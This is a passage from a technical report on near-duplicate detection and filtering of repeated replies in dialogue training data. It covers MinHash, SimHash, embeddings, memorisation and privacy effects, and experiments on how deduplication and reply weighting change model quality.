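For s = 0.8, s^b is about 0.0115. The probability that none of the 450 bands agree is about 0.005, so the pair has about a 99.5% chance of becoming a candidate. The table also shows an alternative that Lee and colleagues tested for a stricter threshold of 0.9.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate, b = 20, r = 450 | Chance with b = 20, r = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 99.4% |
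| 0.8 | 99.5% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.004% |

The program only has to compare texts that agree in some band, which avoids most of the 500 billion comparisons. It computes the true Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and discards the pair unless this exceeds 0.8. It then computes the edit similarity,

1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

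where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. If this also exceeds 0.8, the two texts count as duplicates.

Finally, the program links all matching pairs and treats each connected group as a cluster. Most clusters in C4 contained two texts, but 280 had more than 5,000, and the largest had 250,933.

Clusters can contain texts that are not alike. Suppose each of six ten-word replies differs from the next by one word, in a different place each time. Neighbouring replies have an edit similarity of 0.9, but the first and last share only five words. Such chains are likely when a viral post draws thousands of variants of a reply, and keeping one reply per cluster would then delete some that barely resemble the one kept. A developer can avoid this by comparing each reply directly with the ones already kept.

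This sequence of steps is still in use. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes using exact hashing, then MinHash, then edit distance to clean the training data for a model with 501 billion parameters. To save time, its program sometimes skips the edit-distance check in highly repetitive clusters, the kind that viral posts create.

MinHash can miss many duplicates even in longer texts. In *Improve MinhashLSH for Deduplication on Large Scale Dataset*, Huang (2025) tested it on 1,500 machine-written documents with known duplicates. It found only 54% of the duplicates, though 99.7% of the documents it flagged were duplicates. Huang also tried storing the bands in Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether a value has probably occurred before. On a larger corpus, this cut memory use by 87% with nearly the same results. A standard Bloom filter does not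 count occurrences, so a developer who wants to keep the first 20 copies of a reply needs a separate count.

### SimHash

SimHash reduces each text to a short fingerprint, often of 64 bits. In a simple version, the program hashes every word to 64 bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the value most common at that position across the word hashes. Similar texts have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits.

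Changing one word often alters which value is more common in a short reply, but rarely does in a long document. Replacing one word of "I love it" changes 16 of the 64 bits on average, and replacing one word of a nine-word reply changes about 9. Two unrelated texts differ in about 32 bits. A program that only matches texts differing by at most two or three bits will therefore miss most reworded replies.

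SimHash estimates cosine similarity, but *In Defense of MinHash Over SimHash* (2014) proves that MinHash is better for finding similar items even when cosine is the similarity measure.

### Sentence embeddings

None of these methods can match "Congratulations" with "So happy for you two", because the two replies have no words in common. Abbas and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, compare embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. NVIDIA offers a version of the method that works as follows:

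1. A model computes an embedding for each text.
2. The program divides the texts into clusters with similar embeddings.
3. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster.
4. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as duplicates.
5. The program keeps one text from each group of duplicates.

If a million texts are split into 1,000 equal clusters and compared only within each cluster, the program checks about 500 million pairs, a thousandth of the original number. But it cannot match two duplicates that end up in different clusters.

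The similarity threshold for deleting texts is hard to choose. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), existing systems typically use a fixed threshold, such as 0.95. CuraWeb's pipeline first removes texts with similar wording. Because a fixed threshold removed too many useful technical documents, the pipeline then uses weighted voting to decide which texts with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00 to delete.

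### What goes wrong with short replies

Suppose one person writes "I hope you two have a wonderful life together" and another writes "enjoy" instead of "have". The edit similarity, counted in words, is 8/9, or 0.89. But the changed word is the fifth of nine, so it appears in every five-word sequence, and the Jaccard similarity is 0. MinHash will therefore never pass this pair to the edit-similarity check. A four-word reply has no five-word sequences to compare.

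Longer replies have this problem too. If a reply has n words and one word near the middle changes, five sequences disappear and five new ones take their place. The Jaccard similarity is then

(n − 9) / (n + 1)

provided that no sequence occurs twice. It exceeds 0.8 only if the reply has at least 50 words. When the last word changes, 14 words are enough.

Lee and colleagues' results show how much text length matters. One of their four corpora, LM1B, consists of single sentences from news articles.

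| Corpus | Average length in tokens | Texts that MinHash marked as near-duplicates | Tokens in repeated passages of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 486 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 793 | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 768 | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| LM1B (single sentences) | 32 | 4.86% | 0.76% |

The suffix array removed more text than MinHash on the three corpora of longer texts, but only one-eighth as much on LM1B. The suffix array method only matches passages of at least 50 tokens, and 90% of LM1B's sentences are shorter than that, so it would miss them even if they were identical.

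MinHash found duplicates among these sentences, but the sentences are longer than most replies, and normalisation probably helped. One pair that Lee and colleagues print differs only by a comma after "1979". If the comma counted as part of the word, the pair's Jaccard similarity would be about 0.5, far below their threshold, so their program presumably ignores punctuation.

Lee and colleagues split text into words at spaces, but Chinese is written without spaces between words. A whole Weibo comment, however long, could count as one word and have no five-word sequences. A developer has to compare characters instead, or first run a program that finds the word boundaries.

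Other common settings also exclude short replies. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, compares sequences of 13 units. "Me too" is shorter than that whether the units are words or characters. *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia* (2014) applies MinHash to the character sequences in single sentences, but discards any sentence with fewer than 75 such sequences. The wedding reply above has only 45 characters, so it would be discarded.

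Duplicate tweets often share few words. Tao and colleagues found that duplicate pairs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.21, even when measured on single words, compared with 0.06 for other pairs. A classifier that used only edit distance found 19% of the duplicates, and about half of the pairs it flagged were not duplicates. Adding 21 other features, including word meanings and posting times, raised the share of duplicates found to 43%, with about the same proportion of false matches among the flagged pairs.

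These figures probably overstate the problem for dialogue. Tao and colleagues define duplicates broadly enough to include two tweets that report a band's break-up, one adding "Oh well" and the other "That's a bummer for me". A search engine may need to show only one of them, but as replies they express different feelings, so a chatbot could learn from both.

### Methods that suit short replies

Short character sequences survive small changes better than word sequences. With sequences of three characters, including spaces, the two wedding replies have a Jaccard similarity of 0.74 instead of 0. The table compares this measure with edit similarity on several pairs, ignoring capitals.

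| Pair of replies | Edit similarity in words | Jaccard similarity, three-character sequences | Same message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wedding wish with "have" / with "enjoy" | 0.89 | 0.74 | yes |
| "I love it" / "I loved it" | 0.67 | 0.50 | nearly |
| "I love it" / "I hate it" | 0.67 | 0.17 | no |
| "I can do it" / "I can't do it" | 0.75 | 0.54 | no |
| "Congratulations" / "Congrats" | 0 | 0.36 | yes |
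| "Yes" / "No" | 0 | 0 | no |

Comparing character sequences separates "I loved it" from "I hate it", while word-level edit similarity does not. But no similarity threshold gets every pair right, because one low enough to merge "I love it" with "I loved it" also merges "I can do it" with "I can't do it".

Comparing replies only with others to the same context greatly reduces the number of comparisons. The Weibo part of Pchatbot has 139 million post-response pairs, so comparing every response with every other would take almost 10 quadrillion comparisons. No post has more than 525 responses, so comparing only within posts takes at most 36 billion. Even the imaginary wedding post with 50,000 replies needs only about 210 million, because removing exact copies leaves 20,501 different texts. A program can then calculate edit similarity directly, without using MinHash to select candidates.

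A search within one context misses generic responses such as "me too". A developer can find these by hashing the normalised replies and counting them over the whole corpus.

If a context is still too large, the program can work in stages. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) describes a method that treats two tweets as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. When a collection does not fit into memory, the method splits it into buckets, removes near-duplicates from each, then merges and shuffles the remaining tweets before continuing. Shuffling gives duplicates that started in different buckets another chance to be compared.

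Embeddings can find rewordings that share few characters, and fast software now makes them practical for large collections. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SemHash, a semantic deduplication library, processed 1.8 million Wikipedia records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor. Other models, such as *RETSim* (2023), are trained specifically to recognise near-duplicates. On historical news articles, RETSim's version for whole texts did worse than MinHash when one text was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other. That could be a problem for replies, where people often add a few words to a stock phrase. However, the version that compares parts of texts beat MinHash at every length ratio.

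Two newer systems, *FOLD* (2026) and *PUFFER* (2026), are for corpora that keep growing. FOLD links similar documents in a graph so a program can quickly find likely matches for a new one. This would help a developer who collects new comments every day, but the developer would still have to decide when two short replies are the same.

### Predicting keywords to find duplicates

Li and Li (2024), in *Generative Deduplication For Social Media Data Selection*, developed a method that finds duplicates among short social media texts without comparing pairs. A program first picks a keyword from each text. T5, a small language model, then trains for one pass to predict the keyword from the text. When many texts say similar things, the model trains on more examples of them and should predict their keywords more accurately. After training, the program marks a text as a duplicate if the model predicts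 its keyword correctly.

A capable model might also predict the keyword of a unique text. To prevent this, Li and Li replace part of the model's internal representation of each text with random noise during training. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of texts.

They tested it on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled as equivalent or not. The F1 score combines the share of duplicates that a method finds with the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates.

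| Method | F1 score for duplicates | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing short text sequences | 32.9 | 11.9 |
| SimHash | 24.9 | 1.4 |
| Keyword prediction, small T5 | 52.7 | 5.6 |
| Keyword prediction, larger T5 | 56.3 | 18.8 |

The new method beat both older ones, but its score is still low. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are equivalent, so if the proportion was the same in the test, labeling every pair a duplicate would score about 80.

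Li and Li also cleaned the training data for seven tweet-classification tasks. For sentiment analysis, they removed 51% of the tweets and cut training time by 43%. The average score across the seven tasks rose from 64.4 to 65.5 for RoBERTa, an older language model, and from 69.9 to 70.5 for the larger LLaMA. Deleting the same number of tweets at random lowered the averages to 63.3 and 68.6, so the method is better than chance at choosing which tweets to remove. However, these tasks involve labelling tweets, and the study did not train a chatbot.

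The method may not work well on replies, for three reasons. For a reply such as "Congratulations", the keyword is the whole reply, so the model can reproduce it just by copying the keyword. The method also does not identify which texts duplicate each other, which makes it hard to limit repetition within one context. Finally, as Li and Li describe it, the program removes every text it flags without keeping one from each group, so a common reply could disappear completely.

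### When the program merges different replies

Mistakenly deleting texts that are not duplicates matters more for replies than for web pages. Reflection accepts some false positives for speed, and Huang argues that developers can make up for lost documents by collecting more. But a post has a limited number of replies, and a wrongly deleted reply may be the only one that gives a particular answer.

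The harm also depends on which replies the program merges. Merging "I love it" with "I loved it" loses little, but if the program merges "yes" with "no" because both are short answers to the same question, the model may be trained on only one of the two answers. This risk is greater with embeddings, because opposites often occur in similar sentences and can have similar embeddings.

A developer can reduce such errors by never merging replies that differ in a negation, a number or a name. This would protect replies such as "I can't do it" and "See you at 9", and those that name the player who scored. For very short replies, it is safer to merge only those that are identical after normalisation. To set the threshold for longer ones, the developer should read a sample of reply pairs just above and below it, because a threshold that works on web pages may not work on replies.

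## What has deduplication done for language models trained on web text?

To justify EVA2.0's cap on responses, Gu and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues, who trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the web corpus C4. One version was the original, one had near-duplicate documents removed, and one had repeated passages of at least 50 tokens removed. They trained each model for about two passes over its corpus. They also trained nine models with 110 million parameters, three per version, to see how much the results vary by chance.

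### Copying fell sharply, but prediction barely changed

Each large model generated 100,000 unprompted texts of up to 512 tokens. A token counted as copied if it was in a run of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
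| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass, deduplication had cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. After two passes, the factor was 6 to 9.

The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents from the corpus. When a document had near-duplicates in the training data, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40% of the time. Models trained on deduplicated data still copied such documents more often than unique ones.

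Deduplication had much less effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On validation texts with no near-duplicate in the training data, all three models had similar perplexity. On Wikipedia, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points. Chance variation among the small models was about 1 point, and the comparison used only one large model per corpus. The largest reduction in perplexity that Lee and colleagues report is 10%, which lowers the loss by about 0.1 per token.

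Deduplication therefore greatly reduced memorisation but improved the models' general quality little or not at all. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the models answered questions better or wrote better text. Their results give little support to the EVA2.0 paper's claim that many similar responses severely harm a language model. However, near-duplicates made up only 3% of C4's documents, so deduplication might help more with a more repetitive dialogue corpus.

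Duplicates can also make a model look better than it is. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation data. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the others. Splitting a dialogue corpus at random would cause the same problem, because replies to one viral post would end up in both the training and test data. Keeping each post and all its replies together would prevent most of this.

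### How copying grows with the number of copies

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how the risk that a model reproduces a training passage depends on how many times the passage appears in the training data. They prompted models trained on The Pile with the beginnings of passages that appear in it 2 to 900 times. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, using greedy decoding, produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

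The share of extractable passages rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Given 150 tokens of context, a model with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share extracted. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

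Some of these passages, such as sequences of numbers, are easy to guess. To account for this, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size trained on The Pile completed 40%.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models generate text freely and counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared in it. The models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, whereas a model that matched its data perfectly would generate it ten times as often. They still generated repeated sequences less often than the training data contains them, but the shortfall was far greater for sequences with one copy, which they almost never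 generated. Doubling the number of passes over the corpus roughly tripled the rate at which models generated training sequences, at every level of duplication.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested two of Lee and colleagues' models. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1.43 million different 400-character sequences from its training data. The model trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,000, about a twentieth as many.

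Deduplication did less for the most heavily copied text. Carlini and colleagues tested the same family of models and found that removing repeated passages cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for text with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, but made no difference for text with more than about 100. They suspect that the programs missed some duplicates, because a pair can count as duplicates under one definition but not another. A viral slogan that people paste with small changes could survive deduplication for the same reason.

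Most replies are shorter than the passages in these experiments, so the figures do not apply directly to them. But when message trees are split into paths, each copy of a comment keeps its context. A user who sends that context to the chatbot gives it the same kind of prompt that Carlini and colleagues used to extract memorised text.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds that duplicate counts can also predict what a model will memorise, and that they account for most memorisation in heavily duplicated datasets. On WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, duplicate counts combined with features of the text predicted memorisation better than measures based on losses and gradients for two of the three models. A dialogue developer could therefore find many of the riskiest messages by counting duplicates.

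### Personal details in widely copied posts

A model is more likely to reproduce a phone number from a widely copied post than one that occurs once in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models of one to two billion parameters on data containing email addresses and phone numbers. They then gave each model the text preceding an address or number and checked whether the model generated that address or number.

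In the clearest test, researchers trained copies of Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 addresses and numbers, varying how often each was repeated in the data. The models revealed none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. Each model made three passes over the data, so an item that appeared ten times was seen 30 times in training.

Other models needed more copies. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B output 64% of the private details that had ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B output almost none at ten copies and 62% at fifty, so no single number of copies is safe for every model. The models also learned from the training data to find and output personal details, which may have made extraction easier than it would be from a chatbot.

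If someone posts a missing-dog notice that includes a phone number, and 90 people paste it under other posts, a per-context cap removes none of the copies because each has a different context. The 100-copy cutoff used for Meena and PLATO-2 would not remove the notice either. In DialoGPT's data, splitting message trees into paths could have created hundreds of copies of a phone number that one person posted once.

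Keeping one copy of each text removes most of this risk when the copies are identical. If each person adds a few words, every version is a different text and the phone number still occurs 90 times. Searching for the details themselves is more reliable. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues find email addresses and public IP addresses by their typical patterns and anonymise them. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect passwords and medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

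Developers can also use differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise to the updates. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from models trained this way in 9,600 attempts, even with 50 copies in the training data. But the models became less capable. Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 79% to 47%. The mathematical guarantee also covers only one example at a time, so Kandpal and colleagues recommend removing duplicates even when a developer uses differential privacy.

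### When removing more duplicates did not help

FineWeb is a collection of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly publishes new snapshots of the web, so the same page often appears in many of them. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion of these tokens did little better than models trained without deduplication. The researchers then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page could still appear once in each. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them did better.

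To find out why, the researchers examined a 2013 snapshot. Deduplication across all snapshots had removed about 90% of it, mostly pages that also appeared in later snapshots. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on 171 billion tokens of the removed text, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The pages that deduplication had kept contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

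One explanation is that good pages tend to stay online longer. Suppose a useful article appears in 50 snapshots and a page of advertisements in one. Deduplicating each snapshot separately keeps 50 copies of the article and one of the advertisements, but deduplicating across all snapshots keeps one of each, so bad pages make up a larger share of the corpus. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

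They also tried milder ways of deduplicating across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line. These removed 72 to 85% of the tokens, and all gave worse results than deduplicating each snapshot separately.

A small training run can hide the harm from repetition. Penedo and colleagues imagine 100 identical snapshots with 200 billion tokens each. A random sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document less than twice on average, but training on the full corpus would repeat it 100 times. Their experiments therefore mainly tested which pages make better training data, and do not show that a model could see each page 100 times without harm.

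Other experiments also found little benefit from removing more near-duplicate documents. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that its main corpus still contained many duplicates, apparently without hurting performance. Wang and colleagues at Tencent trained models on about 295 billion tokens from differently deduplicated versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the last three versions in the table, they also removed repeated passages from within the documents.

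| Training data | Average score on eight tests | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu without further deduplication | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 51.5 | 27.7 |
| Same, keeping one copy of each repeated passage | 52.1 | 24.3 |
| Same, removing repeated passages with suffix arrays | 52.8 | 28.7 |
| Same, keeping more copies of short and less frequent passages | 52.9 | 28.1 |

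Removing near-duplicate documents cut the corpus from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion but slightly lowered the average score. Removing repeated passages as well raised the score, and keeping several copies of some passages worked better than keeping one. The best method beat suffix arrays by 0.1 points, too small a difference to show which is better. On web pages containing code, the researchers' method raised the average score on five tests from 38.0 to 41.4.

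These findings are consistent with the experiments in which repetition made models worse, because most surviving duplicates in these web samples probably occurred only a few times, not a hundred or more.

### Repeating good documents on purpose

Corpus builders have since begun to use duplicate counts to decide how often a model should see a document. They remove the duplicates, record how many there were, and repeat some of the remaining documents during training, which they call rehydration. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reasons that the number of copies carries information because many sites may repost a well-regarded article. But website templates can also appear millions of times. According to *K2-V2*, the main benefit of removing near-duplicates is that developers can then choose how often to repeat each document.

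TxT360, an English-language corpus, repeats documents a number of times set by hand. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), documents that originally had 2 to 5 copies appear 3 times, and those that had more than 1,000 appear 10 times. *FineWeb2* considers this a mistake because it found that the most copied pages tend to be worse.

For their own corpus, which covers more than a thousand languages, they used their quality filters as a guide. For each number of copies, they checked what share of documents the filters removed. The share was highest for pages with no duplicates and pages with very many, and lowest in between. Documents in the best group appear 10 times, those in groups with above-average removal appear once, and the rest fall in between. For example, suppose the filters remove 50% of all documents but only 30% of the best group. With linear interpolation, a group that loses 40% would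 get a weight of

1 + 9 × (50 − 40) / (50 − 30) = 5.5

In FineWeb2's tests, this weighting generally improved the models, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all. *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English models, uses FineWeb2's weights for its English web text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese corpus, gives documents with more copies a higher weight but caps the weight for very large groups of copies, which its builders regard as a sign of spam or templates.

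In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce combine duplicate counts with other measures of quality. They also record how many snapshots a document appears in and how many websites carry it. They report that documents with more copies are often better, but give no figures.

A high duplicate count may be weaker evidence of quality for a reply than for a web page. Somebody who republishes an article has usually decided that it is worth keeping, but people write "me too" because it takes no effort. The count might be more informative for longer replies, such as a joke that 50 people copied, but a fan slogan can spread in the same way.

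### Down-weighting instead of deleting

Developers can also keep every document and make the repetitive ones count for less. In *SoftDedup* (2024), He, Xiong and colleagues do this without looking for duplicates at all. They train a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the three before it, then calculate how predictable each document is:

p(x) = [ P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w_N₋₃, w_N₋₂, w_N₋₁) ]^(1/N)

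The exponent 1/N averages over the N tokens, so the score does not penalise long documents. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of about 0.25. Text with many copies scores high because the same sequences appear often in the statistical model's training data.

The researchers sort the documents by score, divide them into 20 groups and give each group the sampling weight

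W = C × (1/p)^T

where p is the group's score, C makes the weights add up to 1, and T controls how much the weights differ. With T = 1, a group with a score of 0.25 gets a tenth of the weight of one with a score of 0.025. In the main experiments, the largest weight was about ten times the smallest.

He et al. trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens from RedPajama, a web corpus that contained many near-duplicates. For comparison, they trained a model on SlimPajama, a version of the same corpus with near-duplicates removed.

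| Test | RedPajama | Near-duplicates removed | Down-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 36.8 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 46.1 | 43.6 | 48.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 15.9 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 3.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

Down-weighting gave the best average score, but removing near-duplicates did better on two tests of factual knowledge. The comparison is not exact because SlimPajama's builders also cleaned the data in other ways. With down-weighting, the model reached the perplexity of ordinary training after 50,000 steps, nearly 30,000 fewer than ordinary training. Calculating the weights took about seven hours on four processor cores, compared with at least 930 hours of graphics-processor time for training.

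Down-weighting also saved 26 to 39% of the training steps on two corpora that were already deduplicated. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from training less on formulaic text, whether or not it has copies. Like DialoGPT's trigram rule, the score also penalizes original text written in ordinary language.

For dialogue, giving repeated text less weight could reduce the influence of both generic responses and viral slogans without deleting either. But a tenfold difference in weight is small compared with the repetition under a viral post. If 20,000 people post the same slogan and each copy gets a tenth of the weight of a rare reply, the slogan still has as much weight as 2,000 rare replies. A developer would need much larger differences in weight, or a cap as well. He and colleagues did not test their method on dialogue.

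### What removal can lose

Some facts may need repetition for a model to learn them. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites earlier research in which models did better on knowledge tests when the relevant names appeared more often in the training data. In the Tencent experiment, keeping only one copy of each repeated passage lowered the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 27.7 to 24.3. But removing near-duplicate documents raised it from 25.9 to 27.7, and raised the scores on the factual tests in He and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that unrelated documents may state the same fact in the same words, so keeping only one copy of the sentence removes the other contexts in which the model would have seen it.

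Removing repeated passages can also separate a text from its source. Many pages may quote different remarks by the same politician and name the speaker in the same words. A program that deletes those repeated words would leave the quotations unattributed. Lee and colleagues warn that a model could then learn the content without the attribution, but they did not test how often this happens.

Keeping one document from each group also discards the different wordings in the others. A developer who later wants to repeat a good document five times has only one version to use. Nijkamp and colleagues therefore keep several versions from each group. A dialogue developer could do the same with a popular wish, keeping perhaps five wordings instead of five copies of one.

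Deduplication removes information about how common each text was. A developer who keeps one copy of "Congratulations" can no longer tell whether one person wrote it or 400 people did. Storing the number of copies of each reply and the number of posts they appeared under would preserve this information and take up very little space. The developer could then change the weights or the cap without collecting the data again.

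## Does filtering repeated responses make dialogue models better?

A developer can test whether filtering helps by training one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, then comparing their replies to messages neither has seen. But as with web text, copies of training examples in the test set can distort the comparison.

### Test sets that contain training dialogues

Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, looked for such copies in DailyDialog and in OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. They measured the overlap between two messages u and v as

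R(u, v) = 2 × (words they share) ÷ (words in u + words in v)

"Nice to see you" and "Nice to meet you" share three words, so their overlap is 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75. To compare two context–response pairs, the researchers calculated the overlap between the contexts and the overlap between the responses, then took the lower figure. Two pairs that both start with "Hello" therefore count as different if their replies differ. A test pair's score is its highest overlap with any training pair.

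In DailyDialog, 23.15% of the test pairs were identical to a training pair, as were 34.49% in OpenSubtitles. DailyDialog comes from websites for learners of English, which probably share teaching material. OpenSubtitles lists different versions of a film separately, including a Korean comedy and its American remake, whose dialogue is largely the same.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned a small T5 model on each dataset. They scored its replies with BLEU-2, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and word pairs a reply shares with the human one. On DailyDialog, the model scored about 34 on the original test set, but only about 8 after they removed test pairs with an overlap above 0.80. On OpenSubtitles, the score fell from 15 to 3. Most of the original scores therefore came from memorised replies. Given "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model answered "Bob! I hear your team won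 the match", a reply it could hardly have guessed without a copy in its training data.

Overlap also distorts comparisons between models. On OpenSubtitles, the score was still rising after 1,000 passes over the data, so a model can look better just because its developers trained it longer. AdaLabel and DialogBERT, which both had published record results, scored 6.7 and 5.4 on the cleaned DailyDialog data, while an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 7.7.

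A test set of this kind is biased against filtering. Removing duplicates from the training data may also remove some copies of the test answers, so the score can fall even if the model has become better at conversation.

Wen and colleagues' remedy is to treat a whole dialogue or film as one unit, delete units that overlap too much with another, and only then divide the rest into training and test sets. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, similarly kept threads together. They split BlenderBot's Reddit comments into 4,096 parts, with all comments on a post in the same part, and set aside one part for validation and one for testing, each with about 360,000 comments. Copies of a post in different threads could still end up in both the training and test sets, as the two versions of the film did, so a developer should also search for copies across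 threads.

### One response per message

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a per-context cap. They trained chatbots on 7 million message-response pairs from Weibo and two other Chinese sites. For one chatbot, they kept a single randomly chosen response to each message, which amounts to a cap of one. For others, they kept all the responses but gave some less weight in training, depending on how often the response occurred, how long it was, or both.

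Three annotators rated each chatbot's replies to 500 new messages for fluency (0 to 2) and relevance (0 to 3). A reply counted as acceptable if it was at least readable and scored 2 or more for relevance.

| Training data | Average relevance | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1.31 | 42% |
| One random response per message | 1.30 | 42% |
| All responses, weighted by frequency | 1.30 | 42% |
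| All responses, weighted by length | 1.47 | 51% |
| All responses, weighted by both | 1.59 | 55% |

The cap made no measurable difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that simply discarding data does not work, but the result could also favour the cap, since the chatbot did as well with fewer pairs. They do not report how many pairs the cap removed. The cap may have had no effect, or a better balance between messages may have made up for the lost data.

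The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. A random cap leaves the mix of replies unchanged on average. The annotators gave generic replies a relevance score of 2 if they fitted the message, so a very dull chatbot could still count as acceptable. Liu and colleagues counted stock replies for several chatbots, but not for the capped one.

A cap of one is also far stricter than EVA2.0's limit of 1,000. A post with 26 responses, the average in Pchatbot, would lose 25 of them under the first cap and none under the second. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether EVA2.0's limit helps.

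### Weighting replies by frequency and length

Liu and colleagues' weighting method multiplies the loss on each reply by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the score

Φ = 0.5 × E + 0.5 × F

E = e^(−0.33 × max(0, n − 3))

F = e^(−0.33 × |L − L_avg|)

where n is the number of times the reply occurs in the whole corpus, L is its length in tokens and L_avg is the average length of a reply. A reply with up to three copies has a frequency score E of 1, and one with ten copies has about 0.10. The length score F is highest for replies of average length. The program divides each reply's Φ by the highest Φ among the replies to the same message, so the best reply gets a weight of 1.

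The paper gives these values for replies to a post that says it is pretty good to be single:

| Reply (translated) | Copies | Length | E | F | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Being single is no good, 23 years of it is too long" | 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| "You'll know the pain when you see happy couples" | 2 | 13 | 1.000 | 0.560 | 0.769 |
| "Probably still crying" | 1 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.665 |
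| "I think so too" | 30 | 6 | 0.052 | 0.248 | 0.149 |
| "Single till now" | 70 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| "Will you go out with me?" | 173 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.039 |

These numbers do not follow from the constants in the paper. With 30 copies, E should be about 0.0001, not 0.052, and with 70 copies it should be practically zero. The weights do not match either. "Probably still crying" should get (1 + 0.176) / (1 + 0.924) ≈ 0.61, not 0.665. Liu and colleagues report that their results depended little on the constants, so the error may not matter much, but anyone who repeats the study using the paper's constants will get different weights.

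Frequency weighting had no effect by itself because only about 0.5% of the responses in the corpus occurred more than three times. All the others had an E of 1, so training hardly changed. The researchers counted only exact matches because they expected that counting similar replies, which their formula also allowed, would be too slow for a large corpus. They had also selected their 7 million pairs for quality, which may have removed much of the repetition. Frequency weighting might therefore do more on raw Weibo data, or if it counted near-duplicates.

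The chatbot trained on all responses was dull even though its data contained few exact copies. It answered "I don't know, either" to 3.3% of 100,000 new messages. If the 0.5% refers to context–response pairs, this one reply was more than six times as common in the model's output as all the frequently repeated replies combined were in its training data. Removing exact copies could not have prevented most of this repetition.

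Length weighting helped much more, probably because most stock replies are short. With both kinds of weight, "I don't know, either" fell from 3,296 replies to 847 and "I think so" from 883 to 59. The share of replies that annotators found both relevant and interesting rose from 10.6% to 18.1%. But adding frequency weights to length weights raised the share of acceptable replies only from 51% to 55%, a difference of 20 replies out of 500, which could be chance.

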